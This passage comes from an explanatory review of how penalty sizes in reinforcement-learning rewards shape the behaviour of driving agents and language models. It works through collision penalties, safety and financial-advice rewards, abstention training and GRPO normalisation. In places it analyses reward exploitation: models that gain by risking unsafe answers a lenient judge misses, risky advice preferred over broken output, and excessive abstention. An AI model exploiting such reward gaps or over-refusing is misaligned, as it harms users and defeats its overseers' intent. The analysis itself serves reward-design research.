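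The break-even chance of success depends heavily on the time limit. In the same paper, the limit was 60 seconds where buildings or other obstacles blocked the car's view. If the turn still takes four seconds, parking loses 3 under this limit, and the break-even chance falls from 83.5% to 65%. With a limit of 202 seconds, parking would score as badly as crashing. A designer who gave the car more time, perhaps to let it be careful, would therefore make a risky turn more attractive than parking.

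### From probabilities to kilometres per collision

A break-even probability is hard to compare with human driving, because it depends on how long the trip is. Knox and colleagues therefore converted it into a distance. At a break-even probability p there are p/(1 − p) complete trips for each crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the route. This gives

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

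The left-turn route is about 0.02 km long and p is 0.835, so the reward makes driving worthwhile even with one collision every 0.11 km. The crowd-driving reward is the strictest of the nine, making driving worthwhile only if the car averages at least 1.02 km between collisions.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported collisions among US drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for the same drivers when drunk, roughly one collision every 2,000 km. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed at that rate would score higher by driving than by staying parked. Under the strictest, this was still true of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often.

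The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are, but this cannot explain a gap of this size. A left turn concentrates danger into 20 metres, while the human figures include long stretches of easy road. A simulator also records every collision, while police records miss some minor ones. The probabilities are bad even without the comparison. At a break-even probability of 83.5%, the agent does better to turn than to park even if nearly one turn in six ends in a collision.

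The left-turn reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to require a collision rate as low as one per 2,000 km. A designer is unlikely to reach that number by adjusting 10 until it looks sensible.

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a ride is worth $20 to a passenger, one death offsets the value of 580,000 rides. Most collisions kill nobody, so the average penalty for a collision would be lower, but the calculation gives the designer a starting point that doesn't depend on how the simulator scores speed.

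### What the comparison with parking leaves out

A car in traffic usually has to choose between going now and waiting for a gap, and only rarely between a risky trip and no trip. The same reward can produce very different results for these two choices.

Under the roundabout reward, a certain crash scores higher than parking, but even a small risk of crashing is worse than a short wait. Suppose the car can wait two seconds and then complete the trip safely, or go at once and risk the halfway crash. Waiting loses 2 points, while crashing loses 623.5 because the car misses the rewards for the rest of the trip. Going at once therefore gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of a crash is below 2/623.5, or about 0.3%, which means a chance of success above 99.7%.

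That figure assumes later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Knox and colleagues make the same assumption throughout, because discounting in these papers usually serves to help the algorithm learn and isn't part of the task. But the algorithm still uses the discount. With the roundabout paper's discount factor of 0.99 for every 0.4 seconds, a two-second wait reduces the value of the whole trip by about 5%, and the acceptable chance of a crash rises from 0.3% to about 12%, even though the written reward is the same.

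An audit describes one gamble at a time. It can't show how often a car faces that gamble, which depends on the roads and traffic in training and on what the car has already learned to avoid.

### Why designers choose small penalties

One defence of small penalties is that large ones can stop a car from learning to drive. Early in training, the car crashes often. If the penalty is high, the algorithm correctly learns that its current driving is not good enough and keeps the car still, which is a form of the inaction trap.

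By the break-even rule, a beginner that completes 60% of its turns has odds of 1.5 to one, so it does better to park at any penalty H above 1.5. If the penalty matched even the drunk teenager's tolerance for risk, the beginner would have to fail less than once in about 100,000 turns for driving to be better than parking.

Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a better driver, such as one that has already learned from other sources, or can give temporary extra rewards that they keep separate from the real objective. They also point out that no single lenient penalty suits the whole of training, because one low enough for a beginner is too low for a competent driver. They suggest that designers first choose the penalty they would want on real roads, then start training with a smaller one and raise it to the full value as the car improves. The penalty has to stay below 1.5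 at 60% success, but it can rise to almost 99 at 99% success.

This answers the objection in principle, though Knox and colleagues did not test it and leave a demonstration to future work. The car might still stop moving if the penalty rises faster than its driving improves. Even so, the objection justifies a small penalty only as a training aid. It doesn't justify publishing that penalty as the objective or keeping it once the car can drive.

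Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight said they had used trial and error. They wrote a reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

Suppose the first car won't move, and the designer lowers the collision penalty until it does. The final penalty then mostly reflects how often that car was crashing at that point in its training, rather than how many crashes the designer would accept. If someone later uses the same reward with a better algorithm, or trains for longer, the penalty may be far too low for the new car. Knox and colleagues add that tuning a reward around one algorithm gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons with others.

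They accept trial and error in two cases: when designers are tuning a temporary reward kept separate from the objective, and when watching the agent teaches designers something about what they want. Based on informal conversations, they suspect the practice is common well beyond driving, but they have no count.

Trial and error has some merit, since it would catch a car that crashes all the time. A reward that fails the audit can still have produced a car that drives acceptably in its simulator. When such a car crashes, it is hard to tell whether the reward or imperfect learning caused the crash, because most of the papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive did not compare their policies by total reward.

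Later work on driving has repeated some of these criticisms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, write that a hand-set collision penalty is often difficult to interpret and depends heavily on the size of the other rewards, as the three penalties of 10 illustrate. They also object that the simplest rewards subtract the same amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The crowd-driving reward partly avoids this by setting the penalty at 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is 1,500 for a collision at 1 metre per second and 100,500 at 10 metres per second. The break-even probability therefore depends on the car's expected speed at impact, and the 96.2% in the table applies only at the average speed of about 1.35 metres per second.

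### A reward for safe and friendly refusals

The same arithmetic works for language models, although the safe outcome is less obvious than leaving a car parked. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a model to respond safely when someone disguises a harmful request. For open-ended prompts, another copy of the model scores each response: −1 if it is unsafe, 1.25 if it is safe, and 2.5 if it is safe and also friendly, for example because it suggests a legal alternative.

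Suppose the model can give a curt refusal, which is certain to count as safe and earns 1.25, or attempt a friendlier answer, which earns 2.5 if the judge considers it safe and −1 otherwise. If the chance of an unsafe verdict is q, the friendlier answer is worth 2.5 − 3.5q on average. It beats the curt refusal when q is below 1.25/3.5, or about 36%. Equivalently, H is 1.8.

This q is the chance that the judge calls the answer unsafe. If the judge catches only half of unsafe answers and gives the rest the full reward of 2.5, attempting an answer has a higher expected reward than not attempting one even when the answer has up to a 71% chance of being unsafe.

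A second reward covers format. The model gets another 1.25 if it puts its reasoning and its answer between the required tags, and −1 if it doesn't. This leaves the 36% unchanged when both answers are formatted correctly. But the difference between correct and incorrect format is 2.25, the same as the difference between a curt safe refusal and an unsafe answer. If the judge scores badly formatted answers in the usual way, an unsafe answer with the right tags and a curt safe refusal without them both get 0.25 in total.

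How much this matters depends on how often a friendlier refusal is risky. For most requests it probably isn't, since a model can usually decline to help with a fraud and suggest a lawyer without saying anything that helps with it. The 36% is relevant to requests where a fuller answer comes close to what the user wanted, and the reward numbers don't measure how common those requests are.

GRPO's division by the spread of rewards also matters here because Wang and colleagues use only three attempts per prompt. If two attempts receive the same reward and the third is unsafe, a reward of −1 for the unsafe answer produces the same three scores as a reward of −100. The size of the penalty affects the scores only when all three rewards differ.

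Their experiments show how much factors other than the written reward can influence the outcome. They trained one model with GRPO alone and another with an added term that pulls the model's performance on open-ended prompts towards its performance on versions that software can check, such as multiple-choice questions. The written rewards were the same, so an audit of them would have given identical results for both models. But on safety prompts built differently from those in training, accuracy was 73% without the extra term and 88% with it.

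### A reward for financial advice

In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) train a model to read a company's accounts and recommend one action. A judge model checks ten things, such as whether the advice cites a real number from the accounts and whether it acknowledges the main risk. The reward is the share of checks that the advice passes, but it is 0 if following the advice would significantly harm the business and −0.5 if software can't parse the output. The model can also lose up to 0.2 for very long reasoning.

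So harmful advice ranks above unparseable output, even when the full deduction for length lowers its score to −0.2. That reverses the order in the server example, where a harmless failure ranked above harm. Ben Shoham and colleagues had a practical reason to discourage broken output, because in early runs the reasoning kept getting longer until the formatting collapsed. But suppose two recommendations would each earn 0.9 if they succeed, and one has a 20% chance of being unparseable while the other has a 20% chance of being harmful. The first has an expected reward of 0.62 and the second 0.72, so the model earns more on average by risking harm.

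The tolerance for harm also depends on how good the model's safe advice is. If the safe recommendation is worth a and the bolder one is worth b when it does no harm, the bolder one pays as long as its chance of harm is below 1 − a/b. (This leaves out the deduction for length.)

| Safe recommendation | Bolder recommendation | Highest chance of harm at which the bolder one pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 78% |
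| 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 10% |

A model will take few risks when it has good safe advice to give, but it has good reason to take them when it can find only vague safe advice. That may well happen with unusual companies, where its judgment is also likely to be worst. A negative reward for harm would lower the chance of harm the model would accept in every row. With a reward of −5, that chance would fall from 33% to about 5% in the second row.

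After training, however, the model's advice seems to have become less risky. Ben Shoham and colleagues matched each recommendation to a type of business action and used past company records to estimate that action's effect on gross profit. The share of recommendations with a negative estimated effect fell from 19.4% before training to 15.5% after it. This share includes any expected loss of profit, not only the serious harm that sets the reward to 0. It might have risen instead, since the reward could favour advice with a one-in-three chance of harm. Advice that passes more of the ten checks may also tend to be safer, in which case quality and safety would rarely conflict.

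### A reward for reusing old fixes

*Learning When to Remember*, by Iscan (2026), concerns coding agents that store fixes from earlier debugging sessions. Two bugs can produce the same error message but need different repairs, so an old fix can mislead the agent. A small program, the controller, decides whether to show the agent a stored fix. It gets 2 for a fix that proves correct, 1 for one the user accepts, and 0.5 for correctly withholding a fix. It loses 4 for supplying a wrong fix and 1 for a fix the user rejects.

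Suppose a stored fix is right with probability p and wrong otherwise. Showing it to the agent is worth 2p − 4(1 − p). If holding back earns its 0.5 only when the fix was wrong, that option is worth 0.5(1 − p), and the two are equal at p = 4.5/6.5, or about 69%. (The controller also pays small costs for time and text length, which hardly affect the result.)

The description leaves open which rewards can apply together, and other readings give other thresholds:

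| Assumption | Break-even chance that the fix is right |
|---|---|
| Holding back earns 0.5 only when the fix is wrong | 69% |
| Holding back always earns 0.5 | 75% |
| As in the first row, but a correct fix also earns 1 for acceptance | 60% |
| As in the first row, but a wrong fix also loses 1 for rejection | 73% |

Iscan treats the order of the numbers as the essential part of the design. The penalty for a wrong fix must be larger than the reward for a correct one, which must be larger than the reward for an accepted one. With the other numbers unchanged, that order allows any break-even probability above 56%. The break-even probability is 69% with a penalty of 4 and would be 81% with a penalty of 8.

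Iscan tried penalties of 1, 2.5, 4 and 8 for a wrong fix, which correspond to thresholds of 43%, 60%, 69% and 81%. Raising the penalty from 4 to 8 therefore raises the calculated threshold by 12 percentage points, but it may not change what the controller does. Iscan reports that changing the size of a reward may not affect the controller's behavior unless it also changes the reward's sign or category. The controller also has a separate term for the risk of a wrong fix, and safety rules can overrule its choice.

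In one test of 56 cases, the controller held back every time, which was correct in 57% of cases and wrong in the other 43%. Holding back every time would be the best policy for a controller that couldn't tell good fixes from bad, because a 43% chance of being right is below the 69% threshold. The result therefore doesn't show that the controller is more cautious than its reward requires. Distinguishing excess caution from an inability to tell good fixes from bad would require a test on fixes that the controller could recognise as, say, 80% likely to be right. The tests also used prepared cases and no live language model, so they do not show how a coding agent would behave with the fixes it was given.

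## Training experiments: penalties for wrong answers

Question answering is the cleanest way to test whether penalty size changes what a model learns. Each response is correct, wrong or an abstention, and software can usually tell which by comparing it with a reference answer. In theory, the ideal policy under a penalty H for wrong answers is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above H/(1 + H). Researchers can train one copy of a model with a penalty of 1 and another with a penalty of 10, ask both the same few thousand questions, and check whether the second copy abstains more.

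A wrong answer to a maths problem does no real harm, so the researchers choose the size of the penalty. Each task also needs only one answer, whereas an agent may have to notice one dangerous command among forty harmless ones. Abstaining always scores 0, but an agent that stops working may leave a problem unsolved, such as a full disk. A model that ignores the penalty in this test is unlikely to respect it under harder conditions, but success in the test may not carry over to them.

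### A single penalty of 1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on factual questions. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". They tested all the models on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the averages.

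| Model | Documents | Wrong, binary reward | Wrong, three-level reward | Correct, binary reward | Correct, three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 70.6% | 12.9% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 63.3% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 50.1% | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 47.7% | 18.8% | 52.2% | 44.4% |

With the three-level reward, wrong answers fell by 29 to 58 percentage points and correct answers by 6 to 10. Compared with the original model, training sometimes improved both. On the CRAG benchmark, Llama with documents went from 43.5% to 19.4% wrong answers and from 48.8% to 56.6% correct answers.

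Wei and colleagues explain the difference with a group of two attempts at a question, one abstaining and one wrong. Under the binary reward, both earn −1, which is also the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-level reward, the abstention scores above average and the wrong answer below it, so training makes the model more likely to abstain on that question. Models trained with the binary reward soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

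The binary reward scores abstentions the same as wrong answers, while the three-level reward scores abstentions higher. Both give a wrong answer −1, so the comparison can't show what a larger penalty would do.

The trained models also sometimes fell short of the ideal policy. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, all four versions scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Llama without documents answered about a quarter of those questions and got only a third of its answers right, although a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

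### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the size of the penalty in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the same three outcomes but trains a separate model for each penalty. They began with Qwen3 1.7B, using penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and 80,000 logic puzzles about islands where some people always lie and others always tell the truth.

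With no penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues report that with penalties of 1, 2 and 5, error rates were under 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but that rate fell back to 10% by step 300.

With a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle. This was a failure of training, because a better policy was available. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 using a penalty of 20, it earned an average of 0.559 per puzzle, compared with 0 for never answering. This is another example of the inaction trap, with a break-even chance of just over 95%.

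The second test used Qwen3.5 4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty | Break-even chance | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

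Each increase in the penalty reduced wrong answers, but by very different amounts. Introducing a penalty of 1 removed nearly half of them, while correct answers fell by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 reduced wrong answers by only one more percentage point and correct answers by almost six. By these figures, the model trained at 1 would score slightly better than the one trained at 5 even if 5 points were deducted for each wrong answer. The model trained at 10 gave about 7.6 fewer correct answers than the model trained at 5 for each wrong answer it avoided, which improves the score at a penalty of 10 but not at 5.

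Mohamadi and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its score on the same problems that appear in the table, so the figures probably overstate performance slightly. They also found that between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation. These mismarked answers make up about 1% of all responses, which matters little at a penalty of 10 but would be enough to make even a perfect solver abstain at a penalty of 99.

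Penalty size mattered far more for medical questions than for MATH problems. Qwen3 1.7B got only half of a multiple-choice medical set right when it always answered. With a penalty of 1, it answered 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. With a penalty of 2 the figures were 21% and 76%, and with a penalty of 5 they were 7% and 87%. The pattern was similar on a second medical dataset, which had much longer questions and was not used in training. The model could already solve most MATH problems, but it was unsure about most of the medical questions, so many of them had a chance of success between one penalty's threshold and the next.

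At a penalty of 10, the medical model abstained on 99.6% of questions. This may have been close to the right policy, even though it looks like the collapse on the logic puzzles. The break-even chance of a correct answer is 90.9%, and no version of the medical model was that accurate even on the questions it chose to answer. As with Iscan's controller, the abstention rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is too cautious.

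To check whether the models abstained on the right problems, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the declined problems to the model trained without a penalty. On the 154 MATH problems that the penalty-1 model mostly declined, the unpenalised model was right 34% of the time, against 88.5% overall. On the 878 that the penalty-10 model declined, it was right 75% of the time. With a penalty of 10, answering at a 75% chance of success would still lose points on average, but the 878 problems probably include some that the model could solve reliably. The logic puzzles include clear cases of such problems. The unpenalised model solved one puzzle on every attempt, but the penalty-10 model abstained on it 72% of the time.

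### One model for every target

Training a new model for each level of risk is expensive, and users may want different levels at different times. An alternative is to train one model on many confidence targets, stating each target t in the prompt and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* and called it Explicit Risk Thresholding. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on maths problems, drew a new target between 0 and 1 for each training example, and tested the model on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition.

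The model's rates of abstention and error hardly depended on the target in the prompt. It abstained too often at a target of 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty, and was still overconfident at a target of 1. Wu and colleagues concluded that random targets make the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy. They describe the experiments as preliminary and followed the model for only 60 training steps, so it might have needed more training.

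*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* makes that explanation less likely. It repeats the experiment with training that works out to about 590 steps, and the abstention rates for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are still almost the same. It attributes the failure to GRPO, which removes the size of the penalty in most groups before the model can learn from it.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty

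GRPO's comparison of an attempt with its group produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose a group contains only two different rewards. A share ρ of the attempts earns the higher one, and the difference between the two is g. The group average is then (1 − ρ)g below the higher reward and ρg above the lower one. The standard deviation is g√(ρ(1 − ρ)). Dividing gives

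- higher reward: (1 − ρ)g / (g√(ρ(1 − ρ))) = √((1 − ρ)/ρ)
- lower reward: −ρg / (g√(ρ(1 − ρ))) = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The difference g cancels, and the penalty with it. Only the share of better attempts is left.

Suppose a group of eight answers has six correct and two wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5, so correct answers are 0.5 above average and wrong ones 1.5 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.866, gives advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. With a penalty of 9, the average is (6 − 18)/8 = −1.5, so correct answers are 2.5 above average and wrong ones 7.5 below it. The standard deviation is also five times as large, at 4.33, so the advantages are still 0.58 and −1.73.

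The result would be the same if the six better attempts were abstentions, or if the penalty were 0.01. A group of abstentions and wrong answers pushes the model towards abstaining, while a group of abstentions and correct answers pushes it away. Each push is as strong at a target of 0.1 as at 0.9. The model can settle on a balance between them, but training does little to make that balance differ between targets. If the same habit carried over to a target of 0, that could explain why the model abstained there too.

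When all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. That leaves groups with all three outcomes. Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct, two are abstentions and two are wrong:

| Penalty | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.42 | −1.72 |

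Training discourages the abstentions at a penalty of 1 and encourages them at a penalty of 9. Applying the break-even rule to the sample of eight puts the change at a penalty of 2. Abstaining is better than average whenever the group's average reward is below zero, and because correct answers outnumber wrong ones two to one, the average falls below zero once the penalty exceeds 2.

Groups containing all three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstaining) were rare in the experiments with RLEC, the method that *Reinforcement Learning Done Right* proposes, and they became rarer as training continued. Eventually, most groups had a single reward, and most of the rest had two. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, wrongly 3% of the time and abstains 2% of the time, only about 3% of groups of eight will contain all three outcomes. As a model becomes more consistent, it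 therefore learns less about the target.

With groups of 16, the same calculation gives about 10%. The larger groups did not solve the problem, though, and they roughly doubled the computation needed to generate attempts. On reading-comprehension questions, the three-outcome groups soon disappeared anyway. On maths problems, more of them remained, but the model's abstention rates still largely overlapped. The maths result suggests that a modest number of informative groups isn't enough when all the others train the model towards a single habit.

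The cancellation also applies to Wei and colleagues' results, because they trained with standard GRPO. In any group with only two outcomes, a penalty of 9 would have given their models the same advantages as the penalty of 1 they used. Ranking abstention above error was enough to produce the large fall in wrong answers, and the size of the penalty may have contributed little.

### Restoring the size of the penalty

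RLEC makes three changes to this training. First, it stops dividing by the standard deviation. In the group with six correct answers and two wrong ones, the advantages are then 0.5 and −1.5 at a penalty of 1, and 2.5 and −7.5 at a penalty of 9.

This creates a new problem at high targets, where the penalty is very large. At a target of 0.99, the wrong answer in a group with seven correct ones has an advantage of −87.5. With the division it would have had −2.65. A few such questions can dominate an update. RLEC draws its training targets from 0 to 0.9, which keeps the penalty at 9 or less, and it also multiplies every reward at target t by

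(1 − t)^b

where b is zero or more. All three outcomes at a given target are multiplied by the same positive number, so the ideal policy stays the same. At b = 0 the rewards are the original ones, and larger values of b shrink the rewards at high targets.

| Target | Correct and wrong, b = 0 | Correct and wrong, b = 0.5 | Correct and wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and −0.11 | 0.95 and −0.11 | 0.9 and −0.1 |
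| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 0.32 and −2.85 | 0.1 and −0.9 |

The third change raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the penalties differ enough for the model to learn that the target matters. Later, smaller rewards make the updates more stable.

The main tests used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The target had little effect on models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding, the TruthRL reward or an ordinary correctness reward.

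Abstention also rose fairly smoothly with the target, in a test on two years of AIME problems with 1,024 attempts at each problem and targets one percentage point apart. It kept rising up to a target of 95%, which was beyond the training range. At low targets, the model mainly abstained where it would have been wrong and kept nearly all its correct answers. But on average across the benchmarks, its accuracy was 81% at a target of 90%, so it still answered too often.

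### Rewards with the same ideal policy

The researchers tested the explanation with ablations, changing one part of the method at a time. When they restored the division by the standard deviation, the abstention rates for different targets overlapped again, which is good evidence that the division caused the failure in this setting.

Fixing b at 1 throughout training also failed. The abstention rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 stayed almost the same, although this reward has the same ideal policy as the one that worked. One possible reason is that at b = 1, as the table of rewards shows, a correct answer is always worth exactly 1 more than a wrong one. In the group with six correct answers and two wrong ones, the advantages are therefore 0.25 and −0.75 at every target, so the penalty cancels out again, though for a different reason than before. The advantages in groups with abstentions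 still depend on the target, but at a target of 0.9 they are only a tenth of what they are at b = 0.

With the other fixed values of b, the model learned to distinguish the targets, though each value had a drawback. At b = 0, it did so early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. At b = 0.5, clear differences appeared only after about 400 steps. Both still gave better overall calibration in the end than the rising schedule. Overconfidence is measured by how far accuracy falls below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. Pooled over all questions, it was 0.013 for the schedule, 0.010 for b = 0 and 0.008 for b = 0.5, compared with 0.049 for ordinary training.

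*Reinforcement Learning Done Right* prefers the schedule because it best preserved the model's ability to answer when told not to abstain. The advantage is small (57.4% correct against 57.0% and 57.2%), and the clearest difference is about four points on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. Each setting also had only one training run. The evidence for choosing the schedule over a fixed low value of b is therefore much weaker than the evidence that normalisation and b = 1 both fail.

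Overconfidence remained severe on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. When told to answer everything, the 4-billion-parameter model got under 5% right and a 30-billion-parameter model about 8%. After RLEC training, their overconfidence scores were 0.381 and 0.368, where 0.45 is the worst possible score. Ordinary training produced 0.389 and 0.372, so RLEC made almost no difference by this measure.

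A second measure scores each response with the b = 1 rewards. On SimpleQA-Verified, the score rose from −0.213 to −0.107 for the smaller model and from −0.309 to −0.132 for the larger one. The models had learned to answer fewer of these questions, but they would still have scored higher by answering none. The training data contained no comparable questions to answer from memory, which may be why the models had not learned how unreliable their memory was.

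### Is removing the division enough?

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on several penalties, and their results complicate the explanation. They drew a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random and stated it in the prompt. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the cancellation should not have occurred. Yet the model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model trained on all five. They infer that the model trained on varying penalties had partly treated the changes as noise around an average.

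This set-up resembles RLEC with b fixed at 0, which did learn to separate targets. Several differences could account for the weaker result. Mohamadi and colleagues reported on at most 150 training steps and used about 4,000 problems, while RLEC had 30,000 examples and about four times as many steps. Their prompt stated the points for a wrong answer, so the model had to work out the confidence threshold, whereas the RLEC prompt gave the threshold and instructed the model to answer only if it was at least that confident. Most MATH problems were also easy for their model, so there were fewer cases where the penalty should change the decision. No experiment has separated these possibilities, so it is safer to regard removing the division as necessary in this kind of training than as sufficient.

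There is also a case for keeping the division. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right* cites Ge and colleagues, who regard it as a way of adapting the size of each update that can make training faster and more stable. It also cites CAL-GRPO, an algorithm whose developers report that normalisation lets the model learn from fewer samples. The division keeps one group from overwhelming the rest, however large its penalty, as the advantage of −2.65 instead of −87.5 shows. When the reward has only two levels, the division discards nothing useful, because the distance between them is arbitrary. With such a reward, RLEC's base model got 58.5% of questions right with the division and 58.2% without it.

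These arguments support normalisation where the order of outcomes is all that matters, as it may have been for TruthRL. They don't help when the distance between outcomes is what the developer wants the model to learn. (Normalising the penalty separately from the task reward is another option, which researchers have tried with agents.)

### Training a reported confidence instead

A developer can also leave the penalty out of training. RLCR, a method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), has the model give an answer together with its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for misjudged confidence:

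- correct: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong: −q²

If the model reports confidence q and its true chance of being right is p, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. With a 60% chance, reporting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.2. The highest possible average is p², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

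The squared penalty is a Brier score, which never exceeds the reward for a correct answer. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it can be larger than that reward. A model with a 50% chance of being right would then average at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Under the Brier score, an honest attempt averages 0.25.

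Once the model reports a confidence, ordinary software can apply the break-even rule by showing the answer if q is at least t and replacing it with "I don't know" otherwise. A developer who later decides that a mistake should cancel out 9 correct answers instead of 3 can raise the threshold from 75% to 90% without retraining the model.

Wu and colleagues averaged the penalty-based reward for answering or abstaining, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, over all targets from 0 to 1. The result is the RLCR reward, which is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Training a model to give an honest confidence is therefore equivalent to training it for every target at once, without drawing one target at a time and relying on the model to respond to it.

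In the experiments, the Brier reward worked much better than stating targets. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, the model gave a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one 72% of the time before training, 79% after ordinary training and 90% with the Brier reward, and the share of correct answers did not fall. On a test of obscure facts, where the same model was right only about 6% of the time, the figure rose from 56% to 70%, so some of the skill carried over from maths, although the model's stated confidence was still far too high.

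Mohamadi and colleagues compared a confidence-reporting model with their separate models on MATH, using the break-even chance for each penalty as the threshold.

| Penalty | Threshold | Reported confidence: correct / wrong | Separate model: correct / wrong | Separate model's lead, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% | 4.4 |
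| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% | 18.6 |

In theory the two approaches lead to the same decisions if the reported confidence is accurate. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a model of limited capacity does better when it learns only the decision it will have to make. Rounding may also explain part of the gap. The RLCR model in the RLEC experiments reported confidence only in steps of 0.1. If Mohamadi and colleagues' model did something similar, it may have given many answers a confidence of exactly 0.9, just below the threshold of 0.91. That would explain why its number of correct answers was the same at thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 but fell by nearly half at 0.91. A penalty of 9, which sets the threshold at 0.9, might have produced a much smaller gap.

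The comparison between RLCR and RLEC is closer. On the measure that combines correct answers, errors and abstentions, pooled over all questions, RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC scored higher with the larger model (0.261 against 0.236). RLEC's much lower overconfidence score at the smaller size (0.013 against 0.090) is misleading, because the measure treats a model that answers nothing at some target as if its accuracy there were zero. A model that met every target up to 0.8 and answered nothing at 0.9 would score 0.9/10 = 0.090. RLCR had this score on four of the eight benchmarks, so it was probably too cautious at the highest target.

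When a developer knows the penalty and expects it to stay the same, the evidence favors a separately trained model at high penalties, though it comes from one comparison on one dataset. Having the model report its confidence suits a developer who has not yet decided how bad a mistake is, or who wants to make the final decision with a rule outside the model. The reported confidence must be accurate and finely graded near the threshold, which is hardest to achieve when the penalty is large.

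## Training experiments: penalties for harmful actions and outputs

An agent can delete a directory it should have kept and still complete its task. A reward based only on the final result scores that run as highly as a careful one. Developers have to score something besides the result to teach the agent the difference, such as the commands it ran or the harm in the text it produced.

### Penalties on single actions

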